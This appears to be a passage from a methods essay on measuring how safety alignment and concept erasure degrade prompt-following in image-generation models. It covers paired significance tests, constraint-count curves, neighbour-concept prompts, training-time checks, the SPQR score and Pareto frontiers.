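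Let $b$ be the share of prompts that passed before alignment and fail after it, and $c$ the share that failed before and pass after. The loss is $b-c$, and for $n$ prompts its standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

For GenEval's 553 prompts, if 10% of outcomes change, the standard error of the paired difference is about $\sqrt{0.10/553}$, or 1.3 points. With two independent samples of 553 and a pass rate of 60%, it would be $\sqrt{2\times0.6\times0.4/553}$, or 2.9 points. The unpaired design would need almost five times as many prompts to be equally precise.

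The paired test depends only on the prompts whose outcomes change. If 35 of the 553 prompts newly fail and 20 newly pass, the loss is 2.7 percentage points, or about two standard errors. That is roughly the smallest loss the test could reliably distinguish from chance.

The table applies these standard errors to the average GenEval losses that Yousaf and colleagues published. To be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, a loss must exceed about 2.6 points in the paired design and 5.8 in the unpaired one.

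| Method | GenEval loss in points | Clear if paired, with 10% changed | Clear if unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 1.0 | No | No |
| SLD | 2.4 | No | No |
| DES | 4.1 | Yes | No |
| RECE | 4.6 | Yes | No |
| AdvUnlearn | 6.6 | Yes | Yes |

The other four methods lost at least 14 points, a clear loss on any reasonable assumption. The limits are approximate. Yousaf and colleagues left out two of the six categories, which reduces the number of prompts, but they seem to have generated several images per prompt. All their counting scores fit multiples of 1/320, as they would with four images for each of 80 prompts.

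Results for a single category are less certain. On counting, DES's 5.6-point loss would be 18 of 320 images, with a standard error of about 3.7 points if the images are treated as independent and unpaired. SLD's apparent 3.1-point gain would be ten images. Neither result is reliable without the paired outcomes.

TIFA is large enough to detect smaller differences. With 4,081 prompts and 10% of outcomes changed, the standard error of the difference in pass rates is 0.5 points. The independence calculation predicts a fall of about two points for RECE, which had the smallest TIFA loss of the eight existing methods.

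Paired comparisons would also help in evaluating language models. Chen and colleagues compared separate confidence intervals for ten safety-trained models, although every model answered the same 200 IFEval prompts. If 20% of outcomes changed, a paired standard error would be about 3 points instead of 5, and falls of 9.5 to 12 points would no longer be borderline.

Pairing works in practice, though the clearest example is not about safety. Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared two versions of their editing system on the same 800 prompts and found a difference of 4.0 points, with a 95% interval from 2.81 to 5.18. In another experiment, they started different editing strategies from the same 200 unfinished attempts and found a difference of 2.8 points, with an interval from 0.46 to 5.15. That interval is about twice as wide as the first, with a quarter as many cases.

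Yousaf and colleagues used the same prompts and seed for every model, so they could run a paired analysis without making any new images. The benefit of pairing depends on how many outcomes changed, which they did not report. If alignment changes the images so much that the old and new outcomes are unrelated, 48% of outcomes will differ at a pass rate of 60%, and pairing will not help. Because they used only one seed, it is also somewhat uncertain whether the result would hold for others. Making four images per prompt would reduce that uncertainty but take four times the compute.

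### Separate categories and the worst one

Category scores show losses concentrated in one ability, such as DES's loss on food or UCE's on 2D position. Reporting the worst category score beside the average would make such losses hard to miss and would take no extra work.

The drawback is that each category has few questions. About 4% of TIFA's questions, or roughly 1,000, concern counting. DES lost 4.3 points on these. If the questions were independent, the unpaired standard error would be about 2.1 points, but TIFA often has two questions about the same count, which brings it closer to 3 points, so even this loss is uncertain.

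Picking out the worst category makes it more likely that a developer will find a loss where there is none, because the lowest of eleven noisy scores is often low by chance. Suppose alignment has no effect and each category has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a significant fall. If the categories are independent, there is a 24% chance that at least one will. A developer could avoid this by using half of the prompts to find the worst category and the other half to measure its loss, or by naming the categories that matter most before the test.

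### Prompts with more constraints

A constraint-count curve plots the pass rate for prompts with one constraint, two constraints and so on, before and after alignment. It would show whether a model handles simple requests but fails on complicated ones, which an average over mixed prompts does not show.

Suppose each constraint succeeds independently 90% of the time in the base model and 85% of the time in the aligned model.

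| Constraints in the prompt | Base model | Aligned model | Gap in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 85% | 5 | 6% |
| 2 | 81% | 72% | 9 | 11% |
| 4 | 66% | 52% | 13 | 20% |
| 8 | 43% | 27% | 16 | 37% |
| 16 | 19% | 7% | 11 | 60% |

A test with single-constraint prompts would show a 5-point gap between the two models, and a test with eight-constraint prompts would show a 16-point gap. With more than eight constraints, the gap in points shrinks because both models fail so often, even though the relative loss keeps growing. The best number of constraints therefore depends on how good the base model is.

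Real curves may fall much faster than this. GenEval gives two points on such a curve, one for prompts with a single object and one for prompts with two. The base model drew a single object correctly 98.1% of the time. If it drew each of two objects independently at that rate, it would get both right about 96% of the time, but it did so only 34.9% of the time. Combining objects is evidently difficult in itself, and alignment made it worse. DES lost 1.5% of its single-object score and 14% of its two-object score, while AdvUnlearn lost 1.8% and 41%.

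No safety study appears to have published a full curve. GenEval 2's prompts are too hard for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so a test for that model would need prompts with roughly one to four constraints. Hu and colleagues designed TIFA to let users add their own prompts and questions, so building such a set would take fairly little work.

A longer prompt can also contain a harder kind of constraint. If the short prompts ask for colours and the long ones add positions, the curve will mix the effect of prompt length with the effect of constraint type. It helps to build each prompt by extending a shorter one, as Saha and colleagues did when they went from "car" to "small red wooden car". The order of the additions should also vary, so that positions do not always come last.

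### Prompts closer to the erased concept

Everyday captions can miss damage concentrated around the concept a method removed. Evaluators could measure this damage with several sets of prompts, each less related to that concept than the last. If a method removed nudity, for example, the first set might describe swimmers and classical sculptures, followed by sets for fully clothed people, animals, and furniture.

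Testing concepts close to the erased one requires deciding which concepts count as close. Yeats and colleagues automated this step with a language model. They asked it three times for ten concepts related to the erased one and merged the lists. They then shuffled the merged list, had the model sort it by relevance three times, and averaged the positions. Rankings from more capable language models tended to match the damage more closely. After the erasure method ESD removed Mickey Mouse, images of the concepts ranked closest, such as Donald Duck and Goofy, changed most, and CLIP classified some of these images as other characters.

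Wang and colleagues instead measured closeness inside the image model. They collected internal vectors for ten plausible neighbours and three unrelated controls, averaged them for each concept, and kept the candidates nearest to the target as neighbours. Loosening the cutoff raised the number of neighbours from three to nine for horse and from one to nine for castle, although the estimated overlap $\kappa$ did not change for either. A curve showing damage at each distance would not depend on the cutoff, which could still affect the average damage over all neighbours.

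A language model's ranking takes little compute and works for any image model, but it reflects how people write about concepts, which may differ from how the image model represents them. A ranking from inside the image model avoids that problem but requires access to the model's activations. With either ranking, someone still has to remove entries that are kinds of the target, such as Labradors when the target is "dog".

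Evaluators could vary distance and the number of constraints together. Four distances, four constraint counts and 50 prompts for each combination would make 800 prompts. The results would show whether a model that still draws a sculpture can also draw two small marble ones on a red table, which existing tests leave open. However, 50 prompts would reveal only large differences within any one combination.

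### Checks during training

Testing only the finished model can understate how much training disturbed it, because the embedding spread ratio can fall early and then partly recover, as it did with DES. With SAGE, the ratio stayed near 1 throughout training.

Yousaf and colleagues argue that the early collapse still harms the finished model because the relations between prompts do not fully recover. This is plausible, but unproven because they did not test images from the intermediate models. Running TIFA on several saved versions would show whether prompt-following falls and recovers along with the spread.

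The check takes very little compute because it requires only the embeddings of a few hundred harmless prompts, and no images. SAGE's training goes through 6,911 pairs of prompts twice in batches of 128, which takes about 108 steps. A developer could check the spread every five or ten steps and stop or adjust the training if the spread collapsed.

It is harder to set a threshold below which the ratio should trigger an alarm, because too few finished models have published figures (0.96, 0.80 and 0.71). The ratio also misses some changes, such as a rotation of all the embeddings together. For now, a low ratio is a good reason to test some images, but the test is still worth running when the ratio is normal.

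#### When the encoder does not change

This alarm would not work at all for methods that leave the encoder alone, such as MACE, because their spread ratio is always 1.

Checking text embeddings alone may also miss damage in newer models such as FLUX. Wang and colleagues found that SDXL's text encoder placed nine of ten concepts in overlapping regions, but FLUX's encoder showed no measurable overlap for any of the five concepts they tested. Erasing a concept from FLUX still severely damaged related concepts. The researchers caution that the comparison does not establish where the overlap inside the network comes from.

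One alternative is to compare what the denoising network predicts. For a harmless prompt $p$ and $K$ noisy images $z_k$, a developer could calculate

$$D(p)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\epsilon_{\text{new}}(z_k,t_k,p)-\epsilon_{\text{base}}(z_k,t_k,p)\big\|^2$$

This resembles the distance that LACU uses to compare two prompts, but it compares two models on one prompt. It would respond to changes in the encoder or the network, and to SLD's steering if it is calculated from the final, steered prediction. It takes more compute than checking the encoder but much less than generating a finished image with 50 steps. However, it measures any change, so a harmless shift in lighting could raise it as much as a missing vase. Nobody appears to have tested it as a way to detect lost prompt-following.

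Generating a small set of images at each checkpoint would measure the loss directly. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), which aims to improve image models rather than make them safer, describes this approach. During training, each checkpoint makes one image per prompt from a fixed seed. The finished model makes four images per prompt, and a second judge from a different model family answers the same questions about them. The evaluation also includes four yes-or-no questions about visual styles that the prompt did not request. A similar check could catch failures like SalUn's, where the same brick wall appeared behind unrelated subjects.

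A developer who tests checkpoints frequently and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to pick a checkpoint that did well on the test prompts partly by chance. The final test should therefore use prompts that were not used to choose the checkpoint.

### One score or a frontier

A developer has to weigh prompt-following against safety, and it is tempting to combine them. *SPQR* proposes a single leaderboard score for safety-aligned image models made from four parts, each scaled so that higher is better. Safety $S$ depends on how often harmful prompts yield harmful images. Prompt adherence $P$ is the model's CLIPScore divided by that of Stable Diffusion 3. Quality $Q$ is a rescaled FID. Robustness $R$ measures how well safety survives further training on harmless data. With equal weights, the score is their harmonic mean:

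$$\text{SPQR}=\frac{4}{\frac{1}{S}+\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{Q}+\frac{1}{R}}$$

A harmonic mean drops sharply when one component is very low. EraseDiff's component scores are 0.988, 0.593, 0.050 and 0.726 after further training on general data. Their ordinary average is 0.59, but their harmonic mean is 0.17. The lower score suits a model whose images are nearly useless, since good safety should not make up for that.

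The robustness part tests whether safety methods still work after a released model is adapted to a new style or language, as developers often do. Most other tests in this field don't check this. When the SPQR team adapted models with harmless data, several safety methods lost much of their protection. CLIPScore and FID generally improved at the same time, so the usual utility scores did not reveal this loss.

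SPQR, though, has the same weakness in detecting lost prompt-following as the evaluations it is meant to improve, because it still uses CLIPScore as its prompt score. AdvUnlearn gets 0.953 for prompt adherence, although two teams found that it lost more than a third of its composition score on a closely related base model. Its overall score is low because of its robustness score.

Very different models can also get the same score, so the score alone doesn't show how well a model follows prompts. SalUn scores 0.809 after further training on general data, and UCE scores the same after further training on other languages. In this comparison, SalUn is safer and more robust than UCE but has much lower quality and prompt adherence.

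Some of the scaling makes the number harder still to interpret:

- **Quality depends on which methods are in the comparison.** Setting aside a small constant, it is 1 for the best FID and 0 for the worst. With FIDs of 17, 20 and 25, the middle method gets 0.63. Adding a very poor method with an FID of 73 raises the middle one to 0.95, though its images are the same.
- **Robustness is 0.5 when nothing changes.** The published formula is $R=1/(1+e^{\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the rise in harmfulness after further training. A flawless model whose safety did not change would score only 0.8 overall. Yet many published robustness values are above 0.9, so either those models became safer or the calculation used some other scale.

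The paper also gives RECE's score in the general setting as 0.608 in the text but 0.956 in the table. The four parts in the table yield 0.956.

Wang and colleagues argue that erasure and preservation trade off, so they recommend judging methods on a Pareto frontier. A method is on the frontier if no other method is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Among the eight existing methods that Yousaf and colleagues tested, AdvUnlearn, DES and RECE are on the frontier for attack success rate and TIFA. STEREO is not, because DES is both safer and better at following prompts.

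Combining those two measures into one number would hide the trade-off between them. If safety is the share of attacks that fail and utility is the TIFA score divided by the base model's, their harmonic mean is 0.90 for AdvUnlearn and 0.89 for RECE. But AdvUnlearn stops almost every attack and lowers the TIFA score by 17%, while RECE lowers it by only 2% and lets nearly one attack in five succeed. Developers of a children's drawing app and developers of a professional design tool might reasonably choose different methods.

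A frontier can also mislead. If GenEval replaces TIFA, SLD joins the frontier and RECE drops off because DES beats it by half a point, a difference far too small for the test to measure. Frontiers therefore need error bars. They also need several settings of each method, since a single setting shows only one of the trade-offs a developer could choose. Testing SLD fully would mean running all four of its recommended settings.

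### A staged protocol

These designs can be run in order of the effort they take, so that only models that pass the early checks go on to the more laborious ones. No team appears to have run the whole sequence on a safety-aligned model.

| Stage | Check | Approximate cost | Tested or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every few training steps | Embedding spread, or change in the network's predictions if the encoder stays fixed | No finished images | Yousaf and colleagues tracked spread, but nobody has tested either measure as an alarm |
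| Each saved checkpoint | One image for each of 100 structured prompts, with the base model's seeds | 100 images | *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* uses one image per prompt, without a safety aim |
| Before release | Paired structured test with pass rates, categories, constraint counts and distances, alongside adversarial safety tests | About 3,200 images for 800 prompts and four seeds, plus the safety tests | Structured and adversarial tests are established, but the paired analysis and graded prompts are proposals here |
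| Before release | Blind human ratings of a sample | About 900 judgements | Proposed |
| After later fine-tuning | Repeat the release tests | As before release | SPQR repeats the safety tests, with only coarse scores for utility |

The checkpoint test is meant to stop a bad training run early, and it can catch only large losses. With 100 prompts and 10% of outcomes changed, the standard error is 3.2 points, so the test would reliably detect a collapse like MACE's but could easily miss a loss of four points.

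Before testing a model for release, the developer should decide how large a loss is acceptable, then require the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss to lie within that limit. Clinical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. Suppose the limit is 3 points and the paired standard error is 1.3. A model with no measured loss passes, because the interval extends only to a loss of 2.6. A model with a measured loss of one point fails, because its interval extends to 3.6. The rule used in the language-model study passes a model unless the test proves a loss, so a smaller test makes passing easier. A non-inferiority rule gives developers a reason to run a larger test, which narrows the interval.

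Developers can concentrate human ratings on the images where they are most informative. If the automatic judge finds that 55 of GenEval's 553 outcomes changed, people could check all 55 pairs and a random 100 of the others, without knowing which model made which image. With three people per image, that takes 930 judgements instead of 3,318. The random sample is essential because the judge may have missed some changes. Each pair in the sample must count as about five in the final estimate. If people find many missed changes in the sample, the developer should have them rate the remaining pairs before trusting the automatic result.
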